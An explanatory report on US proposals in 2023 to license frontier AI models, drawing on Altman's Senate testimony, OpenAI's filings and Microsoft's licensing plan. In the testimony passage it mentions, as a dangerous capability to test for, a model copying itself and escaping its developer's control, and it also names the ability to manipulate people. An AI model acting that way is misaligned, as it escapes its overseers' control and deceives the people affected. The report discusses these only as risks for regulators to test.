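# Industry Support for Licensing Frontier AI in the United States, 2023

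## What a license for AI models would be, and how the idea reached Congress in 2023

Frontier AI licensing is a proposed form of regulation that would require developers of the most capable AI models to get permission from a public body before taking specified steps, such as training or releasing a model. The body could refuse permission or later withdraw it. In the United States, the proposal had its most prominent support between May and September 2023. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, endorsed it before a Senate subcommittee in May. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, published a licensing plan nine days later. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, included a licensing regime in their outline for AI legislation. By December 2026, Congress had not enacted a federal license for AI models. Stan (2026) reported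 in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, in September 2026, a federal power to block unsafe models existed only in a Senate draft.

Two questions remain about the 2023 endorsements of licensing. How much workable design was behind them, and why did companies and senators of both parties make them? Both answers depend on what a license is, because people used the word loosely that year.

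### Permission beforehand

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes a licensing regime as one that authorizes a person or firm to do something the law otherwise prohibits. Because the law prohibits the activity by default, a company may not go ahead if it has not applied or if its evidence leaves the regulator unsure.

The other policy tools discussed in 2023 do not require a developer to get permission first. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), an earlier policy brief from the same group, compares licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing. Disclosure requires a developer to give the public information about a system, such as its training data or performance. Registration requires the developer to give such information to the government. Auditing means checking whether the system complies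 with a rule or standard. Liability is another tool, under which a person harmed by the product can sue, but usually has to prove that the developer is responsible. Congress can combine these tools without requiring a license. A House bill of July 2026 includes model cards (standard descriptions of a model), independent audits and incident reports among its duties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

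A regulator that issues licenses will also want audits and disclosure to inform its decisions. A license changes what happens when nobody can tell whether a new model is safe. The developer has to make a case for the model before it can go on the market, whereas under liability or ordinary inspection it can stay there until somebody builds a case against it.

American drug law shows the difference. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of a common strep drug after testing it for flavor, appearance and fragrance. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to regulate AI models somewhat as the government certifies aircraft, recounts that the liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and that more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year by making firms submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 355. New drugs*, the government must now refuse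 an application if the tests fail to show that the drug is safe, or if it has too little information to tell.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that nuclear developers also need permission, once to build a reactor and again to operate it. In hearings before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, the applicant has the burden of proof unless the presiding officer orders otherwise, under the NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof*.

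Whether a public body can refuse approval is a better guide to a scheme's type than the scheme's name. For example, pesticide makers in the United States go through a process called registration, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits before it approves a product, so Guha and colleagues count this among the registrations that function as licenses.

### Which models, and which step

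A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, limits the term to highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. One of its examples is a model that lets a non-expert design and make a new biological weapon. The definition uses "could" because many precautions have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues concede that the definition is too imprecise for a regulator to use.

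Two kinds of rule can make it more precise. One is a compute threshold, which covers any model trained with more than a set number of operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required reporting but not a license, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. According to *Certified Safe*, no model had passed that figure by the summer of 2024. Such a rule is easy to apply, and a developer can work out before training whether a model will be covered, but it measures danger only indirectly. Guha and colleagues warn that a developer could train several models below the threshold and combine their outputs, and that a small model may still be powerful. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it.

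A capability threshold covers a model when tests show that it can do certain dangerous things. This is much closer to what worries people, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, Altman told the senators it would be the more effective of the two. But somebody has to write the tests and decide which results are too dangerous, and in 2023 the methods were immature. Testers also need a model to test, so a capability threshold cannot by itself determine who must seek permission before training begins. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest using compute to pick out models at first and refining the method as knowledge improves.

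Which models need a license is a separate question from which step, training or release, requires one. A developer would need a training license before starting the main computing run, or a release license before offering the finished model widely, much as a drug company seeks approval after its trials. Anderljung and colleagues think licensing release is closer to existing practice in other industries, but that it may not be enough because thieves can steal a model before release, and developers use models internally and try them on small groups well before launch. They add that a company might never release a model and sell only what it produces.

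A company can release a model in two ways, which a licensing rule would have to treat differently. It can keep the model on its own servers and sell access over the internet, which it can later cut off. Or it can publish the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the finished model, and then anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* therefore treats training, the release of weights and paid access as three separate points at which a license could be required.

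A license to run a datacenter applies to whoever operates the computers, who may not be the model's developer. Microsoft's plan of May 2023 asked for licenses on both the large models and the datacenters that host them. A license can also apply to a company as a whole, whatever models it has. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill in July 2023 that would have required dominant technology platforms, defined by their monthly users and sales, to hold a license to operate. Someone who said in 2023 that they favored "a license for AI" might have meant any of these.

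### Eight design questions

For a license to work, somebody has to settle at least eight matters. The drug statute is a useful comparison because it settles most of them in a single section.

1. Which models does the license cover? The U.S. Code covers every new drug. A rule aimed at frontier models needs a line drawn by compute, by capability or by both, and someone with the authority to move it.

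2. Which activity needs the license? For drugs it is introduction into interstate commerce, with a separate exemption for research. For AI it could be training, either form of release, or the running of a datacenter. Developers also change their models after release, so the rule has to settle when an update is large enough to require a fresh application, a point that Guha and colleagues raise.

3. What must the applicant show? A drug company hands over full reports of its studies, the drug's composition, its manufacturing methods and the proposed label. Guha and colleagues doubt that an equivalent for AI is easy to write. A crash test imitates the crashes that cars actually have, whereas nobody knows the full range of uses of a general-purpose model when its developer finishes it.

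4. What counts as a pass? A developer could run every required test and still leave open which result is good enough. Drug law demands adequate tests showing safety under the conditions on the label, plus "substantial evidence" that the drug works. Export licensing gives officials far more room, and they often decide case by case.

5. Who decides, with what staff and money? The choice is between a new agency and an existing one, and either would have to hire scarce people. Guha and colleagues put the share of new AI doctorates going into government at under 1 percent. A regulator without its own expertise has to rely on the companies for its understanding, and that invites regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape the rules to their own advantage.

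6. What sanctions follow? The government can withdraw approval of a drug when new evidence undermines the case for its safety, and can suspend approval immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. An AI license would need similar powers, and a penalty for the developer that never applies.

7. What deadlines and appeals apply? The government has 180 days to approve a drug or offer the applicant a hearing, and a company that loses has 60 days to go to a federal court of appeals. The deadline on paper can be far from the practice: Guha and colleagues cite a median review time of 2.8 years for the period from 1986 to 1992. In AI, by comparison, DeepMind had a model that beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on a wide range of tests about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

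8. How does the scheme treat small developers and openly released models? Paperwork that a giant company barely notices can keep a small one out of the market, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies to offset the cost. Open release raises a harder problem, because withdrawing a license does not recall the copies. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model. Within a week users had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms.

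A proposal can count as licensing without answering all eight questions. Congress often leaves the pass mark to an agency, which may be wise in a fast-moving field. Coverage, the activity that requires a license, and the body that decides are much harder to leave for later, because until they are settled no company knows whether it must apply, when, or to whom.

### From ChatGPT to the senators' framework

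Legal scholars had the idea well before ChatGPT. Andrew Tutt's 2017 law review article "An FDA for Algorithms" proposed review of some algorithms before they reached the market. In 2023 the idea gained new supporters, whose endorsements came in quick succession.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 19 April 2023: Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, tells a Senate Armed Services hearing that the country needs "a licensing regime" for AI models.
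- 16 May 2023: Altman endorses licensing before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, where several senators also support a federal AI agency.
- 22 May 2023: OpenAI calls for an international authority that could inspect AI systems above a certain level of capability.
- 25 May 2023: Microsoft presents its plan.
- 21 June 2023: Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, launches a framework of his own for AI legislation.
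- July 2023: Anderljung and colleagues publish their paper on frontier regulation.
- 27 July 2023: Warren and Graham introduce their bill on dominant platforms.
- 8 September 2023: Blumenthal and Hawley announce their framework, with a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, as the law blog Inside Privacy (2023) reported at the time.

Matheny spoke almost four weeks before Altman, so the companies did not introduce the idea to the Senate. But industries rarely ask Congress to license them, and senators noticed when this one did. The surviving evidence is mixed on how seriously to take the companies' support, partly because each kind of evidence shows something different. Testimony and press statements show what a person was prepared to ask for in public, and a witness risks very little by agreeing to a license in principle. A policy paper or a legislative outline is better evidence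 of how far anyone had got with the eight questions. Neither shows whether a company would accept a license once one was close to becoming law, and the only good evidence of that is what the company did when binding rules were under consideration. Because it is easy to mistake a supportive remark at a hearing for a plan, or a detailed plan for a commitment, it is safer to consider each kind of evidence separately, beginning with what Altman told the senators under oath.

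## The Senate testimony of May 2023 and OpenAI's written follow-up

Altman testified on the morning of 16 May 2023 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Blumenthal chaired it, and Hawley was its senior Republican. Blumenthal called the hearing the first of a series meant to write the rules of AI. The other two witnesses, also under oath, were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. Marcus had founded AI companies and was well known for criticizing the kind of system that OpenAI builds. The hearing ran for almost three hours. *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record, shows a tentative suggestion becoming a firm endorsement, often in reply to leading questions.

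### The prepared statement

Altman mentioned licensing in one sentence of his opening remarks. After saying that government intervention would be critical as models became more powerful, he said the government "might consider", for example, a combination of licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. He did not specify the threshold or say who would issue the license.

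In the longer text he submitted, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman wrote that the government "should consider" "licensing or registration requirements". The first phrase is stronger than the wording in the shorter version, but the second is weaker, because Congress could have followed the advice fully by requiring registration alone. Altman also recommended incentives for compliance, a process in which many kinds of experts and organizations would help write and update the safety standards, and work on international cooperation. He did not ask for a new federal agency in either version.

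### What the questions drew out

Marcus proposed the agency when Richard Durbin, the chairman of the full committee, asked which part of the government could respond to the dangers the witnesses had described. Marcus said that several agencies could deal with parts of the problem, but that the country probably needed a Cabinet-level organization with the technical staff to follow AI full time. Altman then supported an international body, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent. He argued that American influence over the companies and the supply of chips would let the United States set standards that other countries would have to adopt.

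Lindsey Graham then asked for yes-or-no answers. He first got Altman to confirm that OpenAI claimed no protection under Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Graham then said that nobody can just decide to build a nuclear power plant, because a federal commission governs construction and issues the license, and he asked whether Altman's tools should need a license too. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for this. Graham interrupted him to ask whether the best course was an agency more nimble and smarter than Congress, and Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic about that". A little later Graham proposed that the agency should be able to take a license away, and Altman agreed that it clearly should.

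Altman's firmest statements on licensing that day came in his exchange with Graham, who supplied most of their content. Graham asked about "these tools" without specifying a threshold, and he interrupted Altman as he was about to state a limit. Graham also mentioned the agency and the power to revoke licenses before Altman did.

The exchange with John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, is better evidence because he asked an open question. Kennedy told the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might rush to regulate it anyway, and that some part of the AI community could end up killing everyone. He then wanted two or three reforms in plain English. Altman gave him three:

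1. A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", could take the license away, and would ensure that developers met safety standards.
2. The standards would rest on tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it. One example was whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's control.
3. Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the stated thresholds.

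These parts fit together, and no other witness came as close that morning to outlining a licensing system. But Altman did not specify the values, saying that auditors would check percentages of performance "on question X or Y". Kennedy asked him to send the information, and he promised to. Kennedy also asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. He replied that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

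Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, could not imagine a licensing scheme that would cope with something so vast. She asked whether the witnesses had in mind a body like the Federal Trade Commission or the Federal Communications Commission, but Altman never said which kind of agency he meant. He first suggested requiring companies to label generated images. Hirono pointed out that Congress could require labels without any licensing scheme. Altman agreed, and explained that he wanted the license for the approach to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's, which he thought might be a long way off. He had agreed with Graham that "these tools" should need a license, but on this account the license would not have applied to anything OpenAI was then selling.

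Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, said any law would need a section defining what it covered, and he asked Altman to suggest a definition. Altman thought the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing used to make a model, though he was not sure it was the best. The figure would have to change over time, and might have to fall as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on capability, which he considered harder to write but more accurate. A model that could do "X, Y, and Z" would need a license, and Congress would decide which capabilities those were. Less capable models, including those of startups, individual researchers and open-source projects, would come under a different framework.

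Ossoff asked which capabilities Altman meant. Altman wanted to follow up with a more thoughtful answer, but when Ossoff pressed him, he named the ability to help create novel biological agents and the ability to persuade or manipulate people, or to influence their behavior or beliefs.

The second example does not fit what Altman had told Hirono. Earlier in the hearing, he had named models' ability to manipulate and persuade as one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. Marcus had cited an unpublished study in which people's views changed after they used an opinionated language model. If the test is whether a model can influence beliefs, models already on the market in May 2023 may well have met it, and the license would have applied to them. A legislator could avoid this by specifying how much persuasion, of whom, and compared with what, but nobody at the hearing tried.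 The biological threshold is easier to defend as a line that only a few later models would cross.

Ossoff also asked whether the law should forbid a capability itself or only its use. Altman wanted limits on both what a deployed model could do and what it actually did.

Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and had to create an agency, and he asked what could go wrong with one. Altman worried that it would slow American industry and let China or another country get ahead. He also worried that its rules would impose a burden that a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one could not. He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, in which an agency might appear to act but achieve nothing, and keep out small competitors with its paperwork. Altman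 had described much the same harm to small companies as a result of badly drafted rules, while Marcus was concerned that big companies might get such rules because the rules suited them.

Altman's later answer to Hawley made the purpose of the license less clear. Hawley asked whether the witnesses supported a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, as an open letter had recently demanded. Altman did not support a pause. He said the important things were audits, attempts by testers to make a model misbehave, and safety standards that a model had to pass "before training". In his earlier answer to Kennedy, he had described tests before deployment. Standards applied before training cannot rely on tests of the new model, so they would have to cover something else, such as the developer's security, its plans, or the behavior of its previous model. Altman may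 have misspoken. If he meant it, he was describing a second permission, granted at an earlier stage and on different evidence, and no senator asked him which he wanted.

### IBM's objection, Marcus's model and Blumenthal's warning

Montgomery proposed a different approach, which IBM called precision regulation, with rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. The law would define the riskiest uses and apply the strictest rules to them. People would have to be told when they were dealing with an AI system, and companies would have to assess high-risk uses for bias and other harms. A lender using a model to decide on credit would face such rules, but the developer would not need permission to train or release the model.

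Graham had little patience with this. When he asked whether there should be an agency for the technology, Montgomery answered, "I don't think so." Asked about licenses, she said that some of the tools should potentially require one. She later told Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, that existing regulators had authority in their own fields and that she did not want to delay action on present risks. Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Hirono objected that the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a rule based on use is hard to apply to a product with no fixed use. This was the best argument made at the hearing for regulating the model itself, and Montgomery did not get the chance to answer it.

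Marcus modeled his proposal on drug approval. The developer would have to make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and scientifically qualified outsiders would review it before the developer got a license. He also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. His proposal is close to what the drug statute requires, and it puts the burden on the developer more explicitly than anything Altman said.

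Marcus also proposed a different trigger for review. He worried about products reaching something like 100 million people without outside review. He suggested that a developer might first release a system to one million or ten million people and find the problems while it could still fix them. This trigger depends on the number of users rather than on computing power or capability. It would have applied to popular chatbots immediately, whereas Altman's scheme would not have applied until models became more powerful. But it would also miss a dangerous model with few users. So although Marcus and Altman both answered "yes" to Graham's question about an agency, they were agreeing to rather different regulators.

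Blumenthal did not endorse a license at this hearing. His opening remarks asked for testing, disclosure, access for researchers, limits on some uses, and liability. Near the end, drawing on his twenty years as Connecticut's attorney general, he warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and, above all, scientific expertise. He said one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and gave as examples the Food and Drug Administration, the IAEA and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Marcus, Altman and Welch had each cited one of the three as a model or precedent.

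None of the witnesses proposed a budget, a staff or a way of hiring for the licensing agency. The only comment on who might run it was Altman's offer to recommend people, which would have let a company help choose its own regulator.

Hawley also distrusted agencies because, he said, the industries they oversee usually end up controlling them. He asked why Congress should not just let people sue, since a federal right to sue would need no new agency. Marcus thought lawsuits were too slow, since they can take a decade, and doubted that they could deal with harms such as mass misinformation, where no single false item does the damage. Senators of both parties liked the idea of a license, but Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, had serious doubts about it. His remarks suggest that the hearing did not produce agreement between the parties on a license, although less than four months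 later he put his name to a framework with an independent oversight body.

### How much weight the answers can bear

The form of the questions affected the answers, most clearly in Montgomery's testimony. She told Graham that she did not think there should be an agency for the technology. Later Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, reminded her that several federal agencies regulate cars and asked whether she could imagine the need for something similarly specific for AI. "Oh, absolutely," she said. Booker then asked whether she would encourage Congress to work out the right agency, and she answered that Congress should have the skills and resources to regulate uses of the technology, "So, yes." IBM's policy had surely not changed between the two exchanges. Witnesses usually find a way to agree with a friendly senator who has only a few minutes for questions, so Altman's replies to Graham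 should be read with the same caution.

Altman's replies to Kennedy and Ossoff are better evidence of his own views, because neither senator suggested an answer. By the middle of the hearing, he seems to have been willing to ask for a licensing agency in his own words, after hearing Marcus propose an agency and Graham welcome one. OpenAI apparently had not brought a definition with it, since Altman asked for time when Ossoff requested one.

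An oath helps much more with statements of fact than with statements about which law a witness would support, because a person can sincerely favor a law in May and oppose it later. One of Altman's factual statements to the senators was that before releasing any new system, OpenAI engaged outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits". The written testimony describes the same experts as giving "feedback". OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), filed in June, explains that the company selected its outside testers itself, and it treats the choice of auditors as a matter that needs more clarity. Altman's spoken claim was stronger than the practice his company described in writing, though "audit" had no settled meaning in AI and he may not have intended to mislead anyone.

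Public testimony has its own value because others can hold the witness to it. After press reports in June 2024 about OpenAI's safety practices, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote to Altman and quoted his written statement that AI companies should meet safety requirements, including testing before release. News coverage favored the firmest version of his position. The Associated Press report that Cheddar ran described him as proposing an agency that would license the most powerful systems and could revoke the license. This was an accurate account of what he told Kennedy, but it omitted that his prepared remarks only asked the government to consider the idea.

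### What OpenAI put in writing

Over the next five weeks, OpenAI published or filed three documents that bear on licensing. Its staff had time to write these without the interruptions of a live hearing.

On 22 May Altman and two other founders of OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that AI systems would exceed experts in most fields within ten years, and they proposed an international authority like the IAEA to oversee projects to build such systems. It would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deployed a system. Tracking the use of computing power and energy would help identify these projects. Companies could first adopt parts of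 this voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. The authority would deal with existential risks and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

The post adds a list of powers that the testimony lacked. It mentions licenses only to say that companies and open-source projects working below "a significant capability threshold" should not face "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The founders thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. This confirms what Altman had told Hirono. It is hard to reconcile with the persuasion threshold he had suggested to Ossoff, unless OpenAI meant a far greater power to persuade than existing models had. Quartz noted at the time that it was unclear which models would fall below the threshold and so be exempt from the regulation Altman had proposed to Congress.

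The most concrete text on licensing is the comment OpenAI filed on 12 June with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that was collecting views on how to hold AI developers accountable. The agency received roughly 1,447 comments (NTIA, 2023). OpenAI supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable foundation models, which learn from large amounts of data and can do many different tasks. It suggested that developers might have to register the training runs they expected to produce such models, and that a license might be necessary to create a model likely to be more capable than "models previously shown to be safe".

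This formula would adjust the threshold automatically. Suppose a regulator accepts that GPT-4 is safe. Only developers planning a more capable model would then need a license. If that model also proved safe, the threshold would rise to its level. Legislators would not have to keep revising a computing-power figure, and small developers working well behind the frontier would be exempt without a special rule.

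The formula would be hard to apply, though. A developer would have to know before training how capable its model will be, and the obvious way to predict that is from the amount of computing. OpenAI called a model's unusual need for computing "a promising basis" for additional duties, but gave no figure. It also did not say who would decide that an earlier model had been "shown to be safe", or what would count as showing it. Models also differ in more than one kind of capability. A new model could be weaker than GPT-4 overall but better at designing a pathogen, and it is unclear whether its developer would need a license under the formula.

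The comment was clearer than the hearing about which step would need permission. OpenAI wrote of a license to *create* a model, so the developer would need it before training. Licensees could then have to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security and safeguards. But OpenAI did not say that a regulator would read the risk assessment or could stop the release if the results were bad. Without the power to stop a release, the government would be licensing developers based on their plans and relying on them to judge the finished model. Kennedy had heard a stricter proposal at the hearing, under which a model would have to pass specific tests before deployment.

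OpenAI also suggested enforcing the rules by licensing the companies that provide computing power, an idea that had not come up at the hearing. This is practical because a developer that rents its computers cannot train a large model if the provider refuses to serve anyone without a license.

The replies to the senators' written questions after the hearing came last, on 22 June. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) answered Kennedy, Durbin, Blumenthal and Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina. Kennedy had asked for a list of the dangerous-capability evaluations that OpenAI used and a list of the specific tests that a model had to pass before deployment. For the first, Altman enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's published account of the risks it had looked for in that model and what it had done about them. The card takes up about 60 pages of the printed record and gave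 the Senate real information on what testing involved.

For the second, Altman described how OpenAI decided whether to release a model, rather than providing a list. OpenAI tested completely new models extensively but ran only some of the tests on small changes to existing ones. An internal safety board reviewed models likely to have much greater or newer capabilities and could order more analysis. For some risks, OpenAI set a numerical target, such as the share of outputs in a category that the model should refuse. For others, it relied on judgment and considered whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a reasonably stable point.

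This answer was probably honest, and it was more informative than the promise it was meant to fulfill. It also shows why the promise was hard to keep. Five weeks earlier, Altman had recommended that a government agency require models to pass specific tests, but OpenAI, which had the most prominent model in the world, had no list of such tests for its own use. An agency could not have turned OpenAI's practice into a rule, because another developer or a court could not have told whether a model had met it. The distinction between new models and small changes is more useful to a legislator, since it at least begins to address when an updated model needs a new application.

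Altman gave Kennedy and Durbin the same paragraphs on licensing, which closely follow the NTIA comment. In them, he supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future models and acknowledged that many questions remained open, including how to define the models and how to spare smaller firms. Kennedy had asked which factors were most important for Congress in writing a law, but Altman's answer left out the new agency, the first of the three points he had given Kennedy in May.

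Ossoff's question had no published answer. The contents page of the Senate Judiciary Committee's record lists Altman's replies to four senators, but none to Ossoff. The printed questions include none from Ossoff either, so Altman had no formal duty to reply for the record. OpenAI may have written to Ossoff's office privately. Altman had called a capability threshold the better way to decide who needs a license, but either way, it was not defined publicly beyond the two examples he gave when Ossoff pressed him.

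### The proposal measured against the eight design questions

| Design question | Altman at the hearing | OpenAI in writing by 22 June |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a capability threshold, or a compute threshold as the easier choice; two sample capabilities and no figures | Future models likely to exceed those already shown to be safe; precise definition left open |
| Which activity? | Development and release, with tests before deployment and, in one answer, standards before training | Creating a model; possible registration of training runs |
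| What must the applicant show? | Results of dangerous-capability tests, with self-copying as an example | Nothing specified for the application; licensees could have to assess risks and adopt safeguards |
| What counts as a pass? | Stated thresholds, with the values left blank | No public standard; OpenAI's own mixture of targets and judgment |
| Who decides, with what staff and money? | A new agency; nothing on staff or money | No federal body named; an international authority for superintelligence |
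| What sanctions? | Loss of the license | No penalties; licensing of computing providers as an aid to enforcement |
| What deadlines and appeals? | Nothing | Nothing |
| Small developers and open release? | Lighter treatment below the threshold | No licenses or audits below the threshold; the burden on smaller firms left open |

OpenAI had a reason for treating the most capable models differently, a way to exempt most developers, and a fair idea of what a licensee's duties might be. It was also candid about how much it had not worked out. Its written documents are clearer than the outline Altman gave Kennedy about what licensing would cover and which step would need permission, but weaker on testing before release and on who would be in charge.

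Altman spoke of open-source projects as if all of them were small and well below the frontier. Neither he nor OpenAI explained what should happen if a developer wanted to publish the weights of a model above the threshold.

Deadlines and appeals did not come up, which is unsurprising at a first hearing. OpenAI's omission of a regulator is a bigger problem, because somebody has to set the threshold, judge the evidence and decide when an earlier model counts as safe. OpenAI left all three tasks to a body it no longer mentioned. Blumenthal had warned that such a body would fail without money and expertise. Marcus, not OpenAI, gave the most direct reply on money. In *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), dated 13 June, he proposed that the companies producing generative AI should pay for their own inspections, through random or periodic audits.

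## Microsoft's licensing plan of May 2023

On 25 May 2023 Microsoft published a policy paper that endorsed Altman's call for licensing and supported a new agency to run the system. OpenAI left such an agency out of its filings the following month. Microsoft's paper, *Governing AI* (2023), has 42 pages, about four of which deal with licensing. Much of the rest describes how Microsoft manages AI internally or makes proposals on other subjects, such as computing power for academics. The licensing pages set out a more complete system than the hearing had produced, mainly because Microsoft had considered how a government would catch a developer that ignored the rules.

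### Three layers, with different law for each

Microsoft divided AI products into three layers and wanted the law to give each company duties that fit the layer it controls, since different companies often control different layers. The top layer is applications, such as ChatGPT or Bing Chat, which people use directly. Below them are the models that power the applications, such as GPT-4. At the bottom are the datacenters, with the chips and software that train and run the models.

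For applications, Microsoft mostly wanted governments to enforce the laws they already had. A bank may not discriminate by race or gender in mortgage decisions, even if it uses a model to make them. Existing regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration, would need more AI experts to apply their own rules. This part of the plan is close to the precision regulation that IBM's Christina Montgomery had defended at the hearing.

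Microsoft disagreed with IBM about regulating the underlying models. It wrote that larger models had shown unpredicted abilities that smaller versions lacked. Developers had sometimes learned the extent of a model's abilities only after releasing it to a limited group of users. A bank using a model can hardly check for an ability that the developer has not discovered. Microsoft added that some developers would mean harm and others would underestimate the danger, so the public should not have to rely on their self-restraint.

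Microsoft therefore proposed new law for the two lower layers, with one license for highly capable models and another for the datacenters that host them. It thought a new government agency would be best for this, but did not say whether the agency should be independent or part of an existing department.

### The license for models

Microsoft used "highly capable model" for what others called a frontier model. It wanted licensing to cover only a small number of very advanced models. To identify them, it considered the same two thresholds that Altman had described to Senator Ossoff. The regulator would begin with a compute threshold, which Microsoft considered the best option available, and turn it into a capability threshold "in short order". Microsoft admitted that compute was an imperfect measure and unlikely to last. Like Altman, it pointed to more efficient methods, and it added that entirely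 new designs could also make a compute threshold outdated.

The first part of the capability threshold would cover models with high ability in areas that matter to safety and security. The second would cover models that represent "new breakthroughs" people need to understand before going further. The second part is unusual because a model could need a license because it was surprising, before any test had shown it to be dangerous. This suits the technology, since its developers admit that it surprises them. But like any capability threshold, it could take effect only once the model, or an early version of it, existed. Microsoft named no capabilities for either part, whereas Altman had named two.

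Microsoft used GPT-4 to illustrate what a highly capable model could do. Although this example doesn't define which models would need a license, it suggests that the requirement might have applied to a product already on sale. OpenAI's June formula could have exempted GPT-4, so the two partners may not have agreed on whether it would need a license.

Microsoft gave examples of what a developer would have to do to get and keep one:

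1. Notify the regulator before a large training run.
2. Assess the model's risks, with a focus on dangerous or breakthrough capabilities.
3. Have experts from inside and outside the company test the model extensively before release.
4. Pass several checkpoints along the way.
5. Limit the release according to the assessed risk, and according to how well users, regulators and others could manage the risk that remained.
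6. Monitor the model after release, to make sure that its safeguards work and that people stay in control of it.

The fifth item, the most original, makes release depend on how well prepared other people are as well as on the model. A regulator could, for example, let companies that defend computer networks use a model that is good at finding software flaws, then open it to everyone else once those companies had fixed the worst flaws. Altman's testimony to the senators did not allow for this, since a model would either pass the tests or fail them.

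Microsoft's plan is less clear about which step would need the license. The text describes a license to "develop or deploy" a model. In the chart of the three layers, a model must meet safety and security requirements before release, and the license then covers only deployment. The word "training" appears one layer down, under the datacenter license. Smith's remarks at the launch in Washington fit the chart. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* reports that he wanted licensing so that the agency would know about the testing before a company deployed a model.

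On that reading, a developer would only have to notify the government of its training run, and the government could not block it. But Microsoft also wanted datacenter operators to help confirm that developers had the right licenses for "development and deployment", which implies that developers would need some permission before deployment. This matters because a license for deployment alone would not address the risks before release, such as theft, that Anderljung and colleagues raised.

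### The license for datacenters

Microsoft proposed the second license as a way to enforce the first. Highly capable models need huge amounts of computing power and specialized chips, which only advanced datacenters can supply. A regulator could monitor those datacenters much more easily than it could monitor everyone who writes AI software. Microsoft compared the idea to the regulation of telecommunications networks.

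To get a license, the operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and perhaps show that it complied with export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad. Once licensed, it would have to protect the models it hosted from attack and exchange information about threats with the developer and the regulator. It could also help the government enforce export controls as they changed.

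The best-known part of the plan borrows from banking. To prevent money laundering, banks must verify who their customers are, judge how risky they are and watch their transactions for suspicious activity. Microsoft adapted this know-your-customer principle into three duties, which it called KY3C:

- **Know your cloud.** The developer of a powerful model would make sure that it used a licensed datacenter.
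- **Know your customer.** For sensitive uses, a company would have to know who was using the model.
- **Know your content.** People would be able to tell from a label or other mark that AI had made a video or audio file.

Only the second of these closely resembles what a bank does, and Microsoft had not settled who would be responsible for it. In the foreword, Smith gave the duty to whichever company dealt directly with the customer, which could be the developer, the application's provider or the cloud operator. Later in the paper, Microsoft gave it to the cloud operator and noted that the details needed more thought.

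An operator that knew its customers could also help to enforce the model license, by helping the regulator check that developers had the licenses they needed. Microsoft suggested, as "one possible approach", that operators report any use of computing large enough to look like a major training run, so that the regulator could investigate. This proposal is the plan's main advance on the testimony, and OpenAI suggested something similar in June. If the regulator could withdraw operators' licenses, an operator that served an unlicensed developer would risk losing its own.

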